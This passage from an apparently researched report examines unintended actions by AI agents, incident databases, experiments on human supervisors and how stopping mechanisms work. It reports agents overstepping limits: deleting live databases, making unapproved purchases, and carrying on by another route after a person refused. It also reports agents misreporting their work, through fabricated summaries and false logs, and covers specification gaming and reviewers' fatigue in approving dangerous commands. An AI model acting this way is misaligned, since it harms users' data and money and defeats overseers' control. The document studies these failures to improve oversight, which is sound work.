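Agents presumably made many more attempts on tasks they couldn't finish, so the factor of 47 doesn't show how much more willing an agent is to overstep when a task is unsolvable. Suppose the chance of overstepping is 0.1% per attempt on every task, and the agent has a 30% chance of solving an easy task at each attempt and no chance of solving an impossible one. Within 100 attempts it oversteps on 9.5% of the impossible tasks and 0.33% of the easy ones, a ratio of 29 with no change in willingness. OpenAI's figures don't include the number of attempts, so the effect of longer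 runs on the factor of 47 is unknown. Some of the tasks that agents never solved may also have been solvable.

Bouke did the first reading of all the material alone and designed the questions around the model. A second reader, who had not seen Bouke's answers, agreed with them about whether the agent had stopped safely in 77% of the incidents, but about whether the task was possible in only 55%. The count of six impossible tasks is therefore uncertain. The broad findings about evaluations are more reliable, because safe stopping was a separate outcome in fewer than half of the evaluations whichever way Bouke resolved the doubtful answers.

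### Which control changes which term

Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. Isolation means keeping the agent's environment separate from other systems. Both lower *b* whether or not the agent understands or remembers a rule. A credential restricted to a test system would have brought *b* close to zero for PocketOS's live database, whatever the agent decided to do. Replit's main fix was to separate the test database from the live one.

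However, someone has to work out what access each task needs, and an agent with too little access will keep interrupting people. They are then tempted to give it a credential with access to everything. Railway now lets agents connect with short-lived credentials for the projects that the user selects, which makes the safer choice easier. An agent can still misuse a tool it is authorized to use, so Abdelwahab overstates the case in saying that a fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue.

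Training and instructions mainly lower *a*. They are useful for limits that no technical barrier can express, such as a rule against cancelling meetings that matter to someone. They are weak as the only protection; SaaStr's eleven warnings, for example, did not change *b*.

A retry cap lowers *K*, but if the task is possible, it also lowers the chance of completion. If an agent has a 2% chance of completing a difficult but solvable task and a 0.1% chance of escaping at each attempt, then within 100 attempts it completes the task 84% of the time and escapes 4% of the time. A cap of 50 attempts reduces escapes to 3% and completions to 62%, which is worthwhile only if an escape would be very harmful. Caps make more sense for tasks that nobody has shown to be possible.

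Rewarding an agent for stopping raises *g*, and ImpossibleBench showed how much an option to flag a bad task can reduce cheating. But an agent that stops at random is of little use, since a 9% chance of stopping at each attempt would cut completions of the same solvable task from 84% to 18%. The reward should favour stopping when the agent has evidence that no authorised route exists, such as a missing file it needs.

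The surrounding software must also carry out the model's decision to stop. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was willing to stop and tried to give up seven more times, but a misconfiguration prevented it from aborting its task, so *g* was zero.

A monitor raises *d* only if it can end the run. Records alone don't change the chance of escape, though they may help with the repair. At PocketOS, nine seconds would have been too short for a person to read an alert and act on it, so a useful monitor would have had to pause the deletion automatically.

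### Undoing what gets through

An undo function reduces the harm from each escape, but not the chance of one. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of deleting a database, and permanently losing the data would cost $1 million. The expected loss is $100,000. If an undo function restores the data 95% of the time, and the interruption costs $20,000 in those cases, the expected loss falls to $6,900.

Both hosting companies have worked to make agents' actions reversible. Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that deletions through the route the agent had used could now also be undone for 48 hours. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes automatic snapshots of code, files and connected databases. Lemkin's recovery shows that people need to know such a function exists and should not rely on an agent's claim that it doesn't.

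An undo period has to be longer than the time people take to notice a deletion. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, a 48-hour undo period ends at 6 p.m. on Sunday, and a small firm may not look until Monday morning. The same 48 hours would be far more useful if the hosting company, rather than the agent, immediately notified the owner. The agent must also be unable to delete the backups, or one mistaken command can remove them along with the data.

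Some of the forbidden actions in Ying and colleagues' simulation could not be reliably undone. A supplier may hold a company to a binding order, a refund may be hard to recover, and readers can copy a document before its owner withdraws it. The agent should not be able to complete such actions alone; a second person or a separate system should have to release the payment or the document.

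## What collections of incidents can and cannot count

An operator with a limited oversight budget wants to know which type of unintended action happens most often. Researchers have collected thousands of failures and sorted them into categories. These collections are good evidence of what can go wrong but much weaker evidence of how often it does, partly because of how researchers compiled them.

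### Building categories from cases

A bottom-up classification starts with cases instead of a theory. Researchers collect cases, write a short description of what went wrong in each (called coding), and group similar descriptions. They then merge and split the groups until new cases fit with little disagreement.

Wang and colleagues started with 3,754 records in two public databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which draw largely on press reports. They kept 695 incidents in which an agent had failed the people using or encountering it. Two of the researchers coded a random 200 and revised the resulting groups more than sixteen times. For example, they separated "no timely intervention", where the user has no real chance to stop the agent, from "intervention or handoff failure", where the user tries and fails. The final 12 groups are called failure modes.

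A category is of little use if two careful readers apply it differently. The usual test is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two coders agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If *p* is the share of cases on which they agree and *c* is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Suppose two coders read 100 incidents and each labels ten of them stale orders, but only four incidents get that label from both. They agree on 88 incidents, those four plus the 84 that neither labeled a stale order. They would be expected to agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is 0.06 / 0.18, or 0.33. The coders hardly agree on what a stale order is, even though their labels match for 88% of the incidents.

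Wang and colleagues report kappas between 0.74 and 0.93 for their failure modes. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, reached only 0.3 to 0.4 in a pilot, largely because some cases were ambiguous and coders read fine distinctions inconsistently. After they tightened the rules, two people working separately reached 0.61 to 0.79. Even a high kappa shows only that coders read the rules the same way. They can agree and both be wrong, for example when both believe an agent's mistaken explanation of its own behaviour.

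### Failures of software agents

Wang and colleagues' largest group is "boundary violation", with 261 incidents. In one case, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. The next largest group, with 224 incidents, covers cases in which people can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it.

All 12 modes occurred both at low autonomy, where the user takes part in each step, and at high autonomy, where the agent takes the lead. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less autonomy changes how it fails but does not stop it from failing. That is plausible, but the finding supports it less than it seems to. The researchers acknowledge that their categories came mostly from low-autonomy incidents, which made up nearly two thirds of the total. The categories are also so broad that the 242 high-autonomy incidents would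 probably include examples of every one.

High autonomy accounts for 35% of all the incidents but 90% (54 of 60) of those in which nobody had time to intervene. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion about how common this is in use. Still, this contrast is harder to dismiss than others, and its direction is what one would expect, since a user who reviews every step can often stop the next one.

Other researchers work from technical records instead of news. MAST, a classification by Cemri and colleagues, draws on more than 1,600 step-by-step records of groups of language-model agents attempting benchmark tasks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) reports that MAST's 14 failure modes fall under three headings: problems with the specification, misalignment between agents, and problems with verifying the result.

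Li and colleagues combined 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and sorted them all into 65 types. The mix of types differed greatly between the two sources. Failures of an outside tool or its interface made up 26.3% of the GitHub cases but only 2.8% of those in papers, while planning failures made up 0.7% of the GitHub cases and 8.1% of those in papers. Someone with a budget for fixes might spend it on better planning after reading only the papers, or on more reliable connections to tools after reading only GitHub.

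At least one of these pictures must misrepresent agents in general, and probably both do. A broken connection produces an error message that a programmer can post, whereas a poor plan may leave nothing to report. Li and colleagues therefore describe the gap as a difference in what each source reveals, and do not treat the percentages as estimates of how often agents fail.

Their cases are more useful for deciding where to look for a repair. Of 771 GitHub failures that happened while an agent was carrying out an action, 61% originated outside the agent. The researchers inspected 50 of the 771 and found 17 with a visible fix. Ten of those 17 had originated outside the agent, and programmers fixed all ten there. The other seven had originated in the agent, and programmers fixed four of them in the agent itself. The sample is tiny, but it shows that a failed tool call may have nothing to do with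 the model.

### Failures that nobody notices

Wu studied a personal assistant that Wu built and runs. The assistant handles about 40 scheduled jobs. Between April and June 2026, it had 22 incidents in which something failed while the automatic checks reported no problem. Wu wrote a full analysis of each incident, including how long it lasted and who noticed it.

| What hid the failure | Incidents |
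|---|---|
| Someone skipped an operating step, or the diagnostic tools were themselves blocked | 8 |
| One part of the system swallowed the error or removed its cause from the message | 5 |
| The code relied on a wrong assumption about its surroundings | 4 |
| False but plausible output took the place of the error | 4 |
| The operating system behaved in an unexpected way | 1 |

The silent failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. In the longest, backups to an external disk failed because the operating system denied access to the disk. The same restriction blocked several diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. An overseer's tools need to distinguish between finding nothing and being denied access.

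In one of the fabrications, error messages got into the material for a nightly summary. The language model turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had not happened.

A person reading the assistant's output noticed about 70% of the failures, while more than 4,000 automated tests caught almost none. Wu concedes that the tests' result partly reflects selection, because a failure that a test caught never entered the collection. Selection also partly explains Wu's finding that the checks in place beforehand would not have fully caught any of the first 15 incidents. The checks added afterwards would largely block a repeat of 13 of them, which is more informative.

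Wu sorted the incidents with Claude, which had helped build the system, and no independent coder checked the result. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) may have a better figure for failures in general. It cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

### Robots, soldiers and military software

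To calculate a rate, researchers also need records of the runs in which nothing went wrong. Thierauf and Scheutz had such records for *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems* because the operators of Sentry, an underwater research robot, write a report after every dive. Of 445 dives, 253 had no problems, 168 departed from the plan but met their goals, and 24 ended early. The robot spent about 5,400 hours on these missions, so a dive departed from the plan or ended early about once every 28 hours, and one ended early about once every 225 hours. A collection limited to failed missions would have included the 24 dives that ended early but left out the other 168 that departed from the plan.

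Thierauf and Scheutz classify each event by its cause (hardware, software, environment or human error), the conditions in which it occurred, and its effect on the mission. No single cause accounted for a majority of events. Many of the events were equipment faults or changes forced by the weather, so the counts do not give rates of unintended action. Two language models did the first sorting and agreed on 68% of 387 judgements. The researchers settled the rest by hand, but they could have missed errors that both models made.

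The best-known figure for weapons concerns decisions made by people. CNA, an American research organisation that analyses military operations, reported in 2018 that about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan resulted from misidentification. In one case, troops mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men. The figure is a useful human baseline because it shows that misidentification also happens when people make the decision.

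However, the figure of half describes casualties, not decisions. To compare soldiers with an autonomous weapon, an analyst would need to know how often soldiers considered firing, including the times they rightly held back. As with the Patriot shootdowns, the error rate depends on what the mistakes are divided by. CNA also provides practical evidence about when to protect civilians. From 2009, coalition forces shifted more of this work to the planning stage, for instance by establishing what normal civilian activity looked like. Civilian casualties fell, with no apparent harm to the missions.

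Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, examines four cases to explain how software contributes to military accidents: the *Vincennes*; the Patriot shootdowns; the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS *John McCain* with an oil tanker, in which ten sailors died; and the software used in the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Ding argues that armed forces often let operators try new software only when it is too late to change the design. By contrast, developers had revised the Kabul software repeatedly with users.

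Four cases chosen to test a theory can't show how common any type of incident is. But the *McCain* case shows that a count can depend on when each incident is classified. The Navy initially blamed the crew, and later investigations found problems with the navigation software. A database editor who filed the collision in the first month would have recorded it as human error.

### How the categories match the five types

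None of these researchers sorted cases into the five types of unintended action. The table gives the closest matches, judging by the definitions.

| Type | Closest categories | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Perception interpretation in Li and colleagues (46 records); fabrication in Wu (4 incidents); misidentification in CNA | Fair |
| Stale order | Overextension of delegated authority in Wang and colleagues (44 incidents), where old permissions outlive their purpose | Poor |
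| Specification gaming | Verification problems in MAST | Poor |
| Interaction effect | Misalignment between agents in MAST | Poor |
| Overreach | Boundary violation in Wang and colleagues (261 incidents); part of their overextension category | Fair, but too broad |

The 261 boundary violations are not a count of overreach, because they include an image program that lightened a student's skin and gave her blue eyes when she asked it to make her portrait look more professional. Real cases of overreach also appear elsewhere. Wang and colleagues use the Replit deletion as an example of insufficient control, PocketOS of no timely intervention, and Kiro of overextended authority. They sort incidents by what the user could see, stop or undo, which helps in designing controls but splits incidents with the same type of cause across several categories.

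Stale orders are hard to recognise because the coder must know when the order or the fact behind it stopped being valid and when the agent acted on it. News stories seldom give both times, so coders record what they can see, such as a deletion. Even a detailed analysis may classify the case as something else. In one of Wu's incidents, a system alert remained in the assistant's chat history. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the assistant treated the alert as a task and told the user to change a security setting. Wu counts this as a fabrication, which it was, but the assistant was also acting on a message unrelated to the new request.

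Interaction effects are hard to count because of how researchers divide up their material. Wang and colleagues leave out failures that unfold entirely among agents. Li and colleagues split each report into episodes with a single fault, which makes coding more consistent but can separate the two halves of an interaction. They labeled only ten of the 1,196 GitHub episodes as having mixed causes. MAST covers interactions in more detail, but its categories describe agents that fail to cooperate on a shared task. They don't fit the two programs that raised the price of a book about flies to $23 million, because those programs had no shared task and their failure involved no misunderstanding.

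Specification gaming is scarce in these collections for the same reason that accident investigators seldom see it: it looks like success.

### When the largest count is the lowest rate

A type of action can dominate a database because people often use the agents that take it, or because the press likes the story. In this invented example, three kinds of agent each have one characteristic failure.

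| | Coding agents: overreach | Delivery robots: misidentification | Office assistants: stale orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of use | 10 million | 100,000 | 1 million |
| Actual incidents | 200 | 20 | 300 |
| Share that reaches the database | 25% | 50% | 1% |
| Entries in the database | 50 | 10 | 3 |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 20 | 200 | 300 |

Overreach makes up 79% of the 63 entries but has the lowest actual rate per hour of use, while stale orders have the highest rate and the fewest entries. Dividing the entries by hours of use would correct only part of this error. It gives 5 entries per million hours for overreach, 100 for misidentification and 3 for stale orders, so stale orders still rank last even though they are the most frequent failure. The analyst would also need to know what share of each type of failure goes unreported, which is seldom known.

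The overlap between two databases can be used to estimate roughly how many incidents are missing from both. Wang and colleagues compared 20 incidents from one database with 16 from the other, all with "agent" in the title, and found only six in common, which makes 30 different incidents. If inclusion in one database were independent of inclusion in the other, the total would be about 20 × 16 / 6, or 53, so about 23 incidents would be in neither. But both databases rely on press reports and presumably lack the same obscure cases, so the true number may well be higher.

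Searching the databases also misses relevant incidents. When the researchers checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their search had passed over, 23 were relevant. At that rate, they missed about 230 incidents, in addition to the 695 they found. None of the 23 needed a new category, which suggests the categories cover most incidents, but with so small a sample, as many as 12% of the missed incidents could still need one.

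Near misses are even less likely to appear. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the OECD and the EU's AI Act define incidents mainly by harm that has occurred, while the AI Incident Database also accepts near harm. Two collections can therefore have different counts for the same month and both be correct. Other high-risk industries track near misses systematically, but AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

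What counts as one incident is also unclear. Sidhu and colleagues list as open problems whether a recurring failure is one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model spread over many deployments. The choice can change a total a great deal. For example, Li and colleagues counted 1,196 episodes from 467 reports. Wang and colleagues allowed several modes per incident and assigned 1,142 labels to 695 incidents, so their percentages add up to 164%.

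The same event can also fall under different headings in different classifications. The purchase of the eggs is a boundary violation in a classification by what the agent did, a financial loss in one by harm, and a missing approval gate in one by safeguards. All three labels are correct, so the AI Incident Database hosts several classifications side by side, although nobody has applied any of them to all its entries.

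### What an incident record should contain

Better records would help investigators reduce some of these problems. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses two crashes that involved the same model of autonomous vehicle and caused similar injuries. In one, a vehicle braked unexpectedly, and in the other, the software misidentified a stop sign. A database without details of the surroundings might give both crashes the same label, although they need different fixes.

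Ezell and colleagues want every report to name the exact version of the model and the surrounding system, the tools the agent had, and what those tools allowed it to do, and to include the activity log with private information removed. They want developers to keep the full version for investigators: all inputs and outputs with their times, the model's written reasoning, a history of changes to the system, how the agent gained access to each tool, and the tool's state before and after.

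Sidhu and colleagues propose a form on which the reporter gives the dates an incident started, was discovered and ended, and marks each date as known, estimated or unknown. The form also covers the agent's level of autonomy, its intended and actual use, and its interactions with other systems. The first report can be brief, and follow-up reports add causes as investigators find them.

Together, the two proposals would supply much of what an investigator needs to tell the five types apart, but not all of it.

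| Type | What the investigator needs | Is it in the proposals? |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | What the agent received as input, and what was really there | Mostly, through full logs and the state of the tools |
| Stale order | When someone last confirmed the order and the facts behind it | Partly; logs date the order, but not the last check of the facts |
| Specification gaming | The written goal, its purpose, and a result the agent was not trying to improve | Partly; neither asks for an independent measure of success |
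| Interaction effect | Logs from all the agents involved, on a common clock | Partly; the form asks about other systems, but one operator may not have their logs |
| Overreach | What the operator allowed, and which credentials the agent used | Mostly, through the instructions and the record of how the agent gained access |

Two extra fields would therefore help a good deal: the date someone last verified the order and the result of a check outside the agent's goal. Both are short enough to include in a first report.

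Full logs are harder to obtain because they contain private messages and business secrets. Some paying customers have terms under which the developer stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic by default kept inputs and outputs for 30 days, and suggest longer storage where an agent handles money or has access to users' accounts. Silent failures are a reason to keep logs longer, since by the time anyone found the cause of Wu's 60-day failure, a 30-day log would no longer cover its start.

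Even a perfect incident report describes only one run that went wrong. To make it possible to calculate incident rates, operators would also have to publish how many hours or tasks their agents completed without trouble. Sentry's operators do this by writing up every dive.

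## Experiments on people who supervise automated systems

Experimenters can plant faults in an automated system, count how many the supervisor misses, and time how long the supervisor takes to act on the rest. Collections of incidents can't show how many failures a supervisor missed.

### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British radar operators looking for submarines tended to miss echoes late in their watches. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in the laboratory and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps for two hours, and were asked to press a key whenever it made a double step, which happened 12 times every half-hour. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour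 after that, so most of the decline came early in the session.

People are also more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Someone who supervises a good agent is likewise looking for rare errors, and each improvement to the agent makes them rarer.

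Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people, including taking over when the machine fails. But operators who seldom do the job by hand lose practice at it, so they are least prepared when they have to take over. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), applies this argument to language-model agents. For instance, a programmer whose agent writes all the code gets less practice at the reasoning needed to check it. Much of the paper's evidence on lost skill comes from other kinds of automation.

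### Relying on an aid that is usually right

When an automated aid monitors a system, people look less carefully for events the aid misses. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) tested this in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, using a simulated flight task with 80 students. All the students had instruments that were always correct, and half also had a computer that monitored the systems and recommended actions. When the computer failed to report an event, 59% of responses in the group using it were correct, compared with 97% in the group without it. When the computer gave advice that the instruments contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

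*Automation*, a report from the same line of research, found that people performed modestly better with the aid on events it handled correctly. Whether the aid is worth having depends on how often it fails and how much harm those failures do.

Adding a second person may not prevent many errors. In another experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong advice as often as people working alone. A two-person sign-off could have the same weakness if both people look at the same screen.

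In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), Wickens and Dixon combined 20 studies of imperfect diagnostic aids. They estimated that an aid less than about 70% reliable was worse than no aid. Reliability mattered most when people were busy, presumably because they had less time to check the aid's advice. The estimate comes from a trend across very different tasks, so it can serve as a rough warning but not as a standard for approving products.

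Overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a monitor detects rare events. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time. An operator needs to know both the share of harmful actions the monitor misses and the share of its alarms that are false.

### Taking back control

Even a supervisor who receives a clear warning needs time to act on it. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), Zhang, de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies and found that drivers needed about 2.7 seconds on average to take back control. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to nearly 20.

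Slow drivers matter more to a designer than the average driver. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested how quickly 26 drivers in a simulator resumed control when there was no emergency. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 for those who had been reading, and the slowest driver took almost 26. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 140 metres in 4.6 seconds and 800 metres in 26. By comparison, Uber's software in Tempe sounded its warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

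Supervisors have even less time to stop faster agents. Knight Capital's router made about 1,500 trades a second, so someone who stopped it 2.7 seconds after an alarm would still have let through about 4,000 trades.

### How often people approve an agent's requests

Language-model agents often wait for approval, so the people supervising them can decide without time pressure. The evidence on how well people use that time comes largely from coding agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

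Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue may explain the drop, but it can't explain why about five in six testers approved the command early in a session.

The company published these results to justify replacing most requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no code to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone protecting a real database. Still, they refused six of the 116 commands that the check allowed, which suggests that a tired human is a poor backup for it.

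Approval also changes with experience. According to Blockchain News, Anthropic's earlier study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users automatically approved all the agent's actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to stepping in when something looks wrong. The figures don't show whether they step in soon enough, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from other beginners from the start.

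A long run of approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than trust, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. This is a problem for tools that use past approvals to decide what to allow in future. Refusals can also fail to stop an agent. One practitioner turned down several requests, but the agent carried on by another route.

### Requests that show what the agent will touch

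Overreach has the most direct test of any type of unintended action. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people who did not work in software to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or adding $12 of travel insurance, went beyond the assigned task. Each request described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved.

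The 34 people who had to approve every action distinguished fairly well between actions the task required, of which they allowed 94%, and unauthorised actions, of which they blocked 59.6%. Among the unauthorised actions, they approved a call to the airport 88% of the time but a public post about the user's travels only 21% of the time. This suggests that they judged actions more by whether they were harmful or useful than by whether anyone had authorised them. Some approvals of unauthorised actions may not have been mistakes, since a user who is offered travel insurance may want it.

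Yan's participants did far better than Anthropic's testers, but the wording of the requests may not be the reason. More than a third of the actions in Yan's study were overreach, while Anthropic planted one bad command per session. Neither study varied only the wording.

Further evidence that wording matters comes from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and users' files. In 31 of them, the approval request showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, someone who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script also approves anything hidden in the script. In another 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval.

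Even when each request is clear, a person who approves every step may never have approved the result. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) imagines a record of 47 approvals that doesn't show where they lead. The essay is an opinion piece with no measurements. Reviewing the whole plan would address the problem, and Claude Code's users do seem to read plans more critically.

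### Checking the agent's own account

Reviewers do worse when their only evidence is the agent's own account. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 people to use a web-browsing agent. One task was to compare annual passes with daily tickets for a family visiting the Seattle Aquarium. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. In another task, the agent's log listed three items in a shopping cart that contained two, and the participant believed the log.

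In a second study, people judged tasks that an agent had finished. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the process looked reasonable. Each display came with different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap.

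These were small studies of web searches, so it is an inference that a weapon crew would also accept a mistaken symbol on a screen. The Patriot crews, however, provide real cases.

### Work that looks finished

Programmers can readily accept faulty code that passes its tests. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people short programming tasks and an agent that sometimes returned code with a hidden defect. Participants knew that the supplied tests covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

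In one task, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants made some extra check in 65 of the 71 cases, but produced evidence that could expose the defect in only 35, and in five of those they didn't recognise the defect. Tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes on average, and the others took 5.8.

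The researchers planted these defects, so the agent was not gaming the tests. The experiment shows that people approve faulty work when it passes the visible tests. They would probably also approve deliberately gamed work, since it usually passes those tests too, but the experiment did not test this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) reports interviews in which some developers treated test results as a guarantee that code was correct.

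### Auditing, live monitoring and steering in a laboratory

For *The Oversight Fallacy* (published by the research institute Data & Society, July 2026), Passi and Singh followed a biology laboratory that was testing agents on routine analysis. Their qualitative study describes how experts miss faults but gives no detection rates.

Auditing means reviewing the work afterwards. In one task, an agent had to calculate the average speed of each fruit fly in a video, then average those speeds. It used a single fly to represent them all. By chance that fly was typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the team discovered the shortcut only by reviewing the agent's steps. Such a review can be long. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. Reading them at 240 words a minute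 takes half an hour.

For live monitoring, the lead researcher used a simple plot of the fly's left and right leg tips. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if the two lines did not, something had gone wrong earlier. The check relies on how flies walk and does not depend on the agent's account. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen if an agent confuses programming languages that count from zero with those that count from one.

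Steering means setting the task and its limits beforehand. The team had to choose between short instructions, which left the agent to guess the method, and detailed ones, which could give away the solution. In one small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with detailed ones. Passi and Singh conclude that a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell what the agent has done.

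### What a reviewer can catch, by type

The experiments cover the five types unevenly.

| Type | What a reviewer tends to do | Tested or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification | Miss it when the only evidence is the agent's own picture | Tested on web tasks; inferred for weapons and robots |
| Stale order | Approve it if the reviewer also believes the outdated fact | Inferred |
| Specification gaming | Pass work that looks finished and succeeds on visible tests | Tested with planted defects; inferred for deliberate gaming |
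| Interaction effect | Fail to see it in one agent's log | Inferred |
| Overreach | Catch a good part of it when the request names what the agent will touch | Tested in a simulation; the benefit of the wording itself is inferred |

None of these experiments gave supervisors one agent's log and asked them to find harm caused by interactions between several agents. The inference rests on cases such as the two booksellers, where each program's pricing rule looked sensible by itself.

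### How much a person can review

Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to review. Reviewing all of them takes four hours and ten minutes. If only 20 of the actions are irreversible and the agent asks only about those, the reviews take ten minutes. A reviewer with an hour could instead spend three minutes on each request.

Reviewing fewer requests also improves attention, though not by enough. If reviewers caught dangerous requests at Anthropic's rates, 17% among the first 50 requests and 5% after that, a person reviewing all 500 would catch about 6% of the dangerous ones, and a person reviewing 20 would catch 17%. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that sending too many actions to a reviewer who tires can make an agent less safe.

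A person or a program also has to pick out the 20 irreversible actions. Yan tested a language model that sorted software tools by what they could do. When it had to stop every tool in a forbidden category, it missed 14% of them and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. If those rates carried over, the model would let about three of the 20 actions through and add 19 harmless ones to the queue, and the reviews would take 18 minutes instead of ten. Yan's test set was deliberately difficult, so the model might make fewer errors on an ordinary day.

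Agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a test of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points when they worked alone. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. At 500 tasks a day, that is a difference of 48 reviews a day.

### How much training, displays and fewer requests restore

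Many researchers think these results come more from badly designed jobs than from fixed human limits. Mackworth's own work supports this view. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance, and so did those who were told after each signal whether they had caught it. Mitchell and colleagues likewise recommend rotating reviewers and training them to recognise fatigue.

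Feedback also helped the programmers. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed them the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They did not check more often, but their checks were better targeted. Some of the gain may have come from practice, or from suspecting a trap. Alertness may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between, though this second group had only six people.

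In the experiment with crews, Skitka and colleagues found that teaching people about over-reliance on automation made them less likely to follow wrong advice, but no better at noticing events the computer did not flag. In a separate study of pilots used to highly automated cockpits, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that those who felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. However, the researchers' attempt to make pilots accountable had no significant effect, so the feeling may be more common among careful pilots.

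Better displays have so far helped people find errors faster more than they have improved accuracy. In their final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average with the new display and 271 with the old one, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. People who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. All of these differences are uncertain because the study had only 12 participants.

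In Yan's experiment, showing people fewer requests did not help by itself. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had singled out, including all seven cases of overreach, and blocked 54% of the overreach. A third group wrote its own rules in advance and blocked about 40%. Its members mostly chose "ask me", then approved two thirds of the overreach when the assistant asked.

The optimists are therefore right that supervisors can do much better than Anthropic's testers did, but the best-supported ways to improve supervision are rest, feedback and evidence that does not come from the agent. Cutting the number of requests helps mainly by making time for these. Feedback also takes more than good screen design. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) followed tutors who reviewed AI conversations for three months, and they remained unsure whether their interventions mattered,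 despite changes to the interface.

An operator can both measure reviewers and give them feedback by planting known errors among the requests, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends. A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, their true detection rate could plausibly be between about 36% and 81%. Planting more errors narrows the range, but each one takes up some of the reviewer's attention, which the operator is trying to measure.

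## How well stopping mechanisms work

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to stop the agent, which takes five steps:

1. *Trigger.* A person or a program decides that the agent must stop.
2. *Signal.* The command reaches the agent, or the system that controls its access.
3. *Obedience.* The agent stops acting, willingly or not.
4. *Safe state.* The agent ends up in a condition that causes no further harm.
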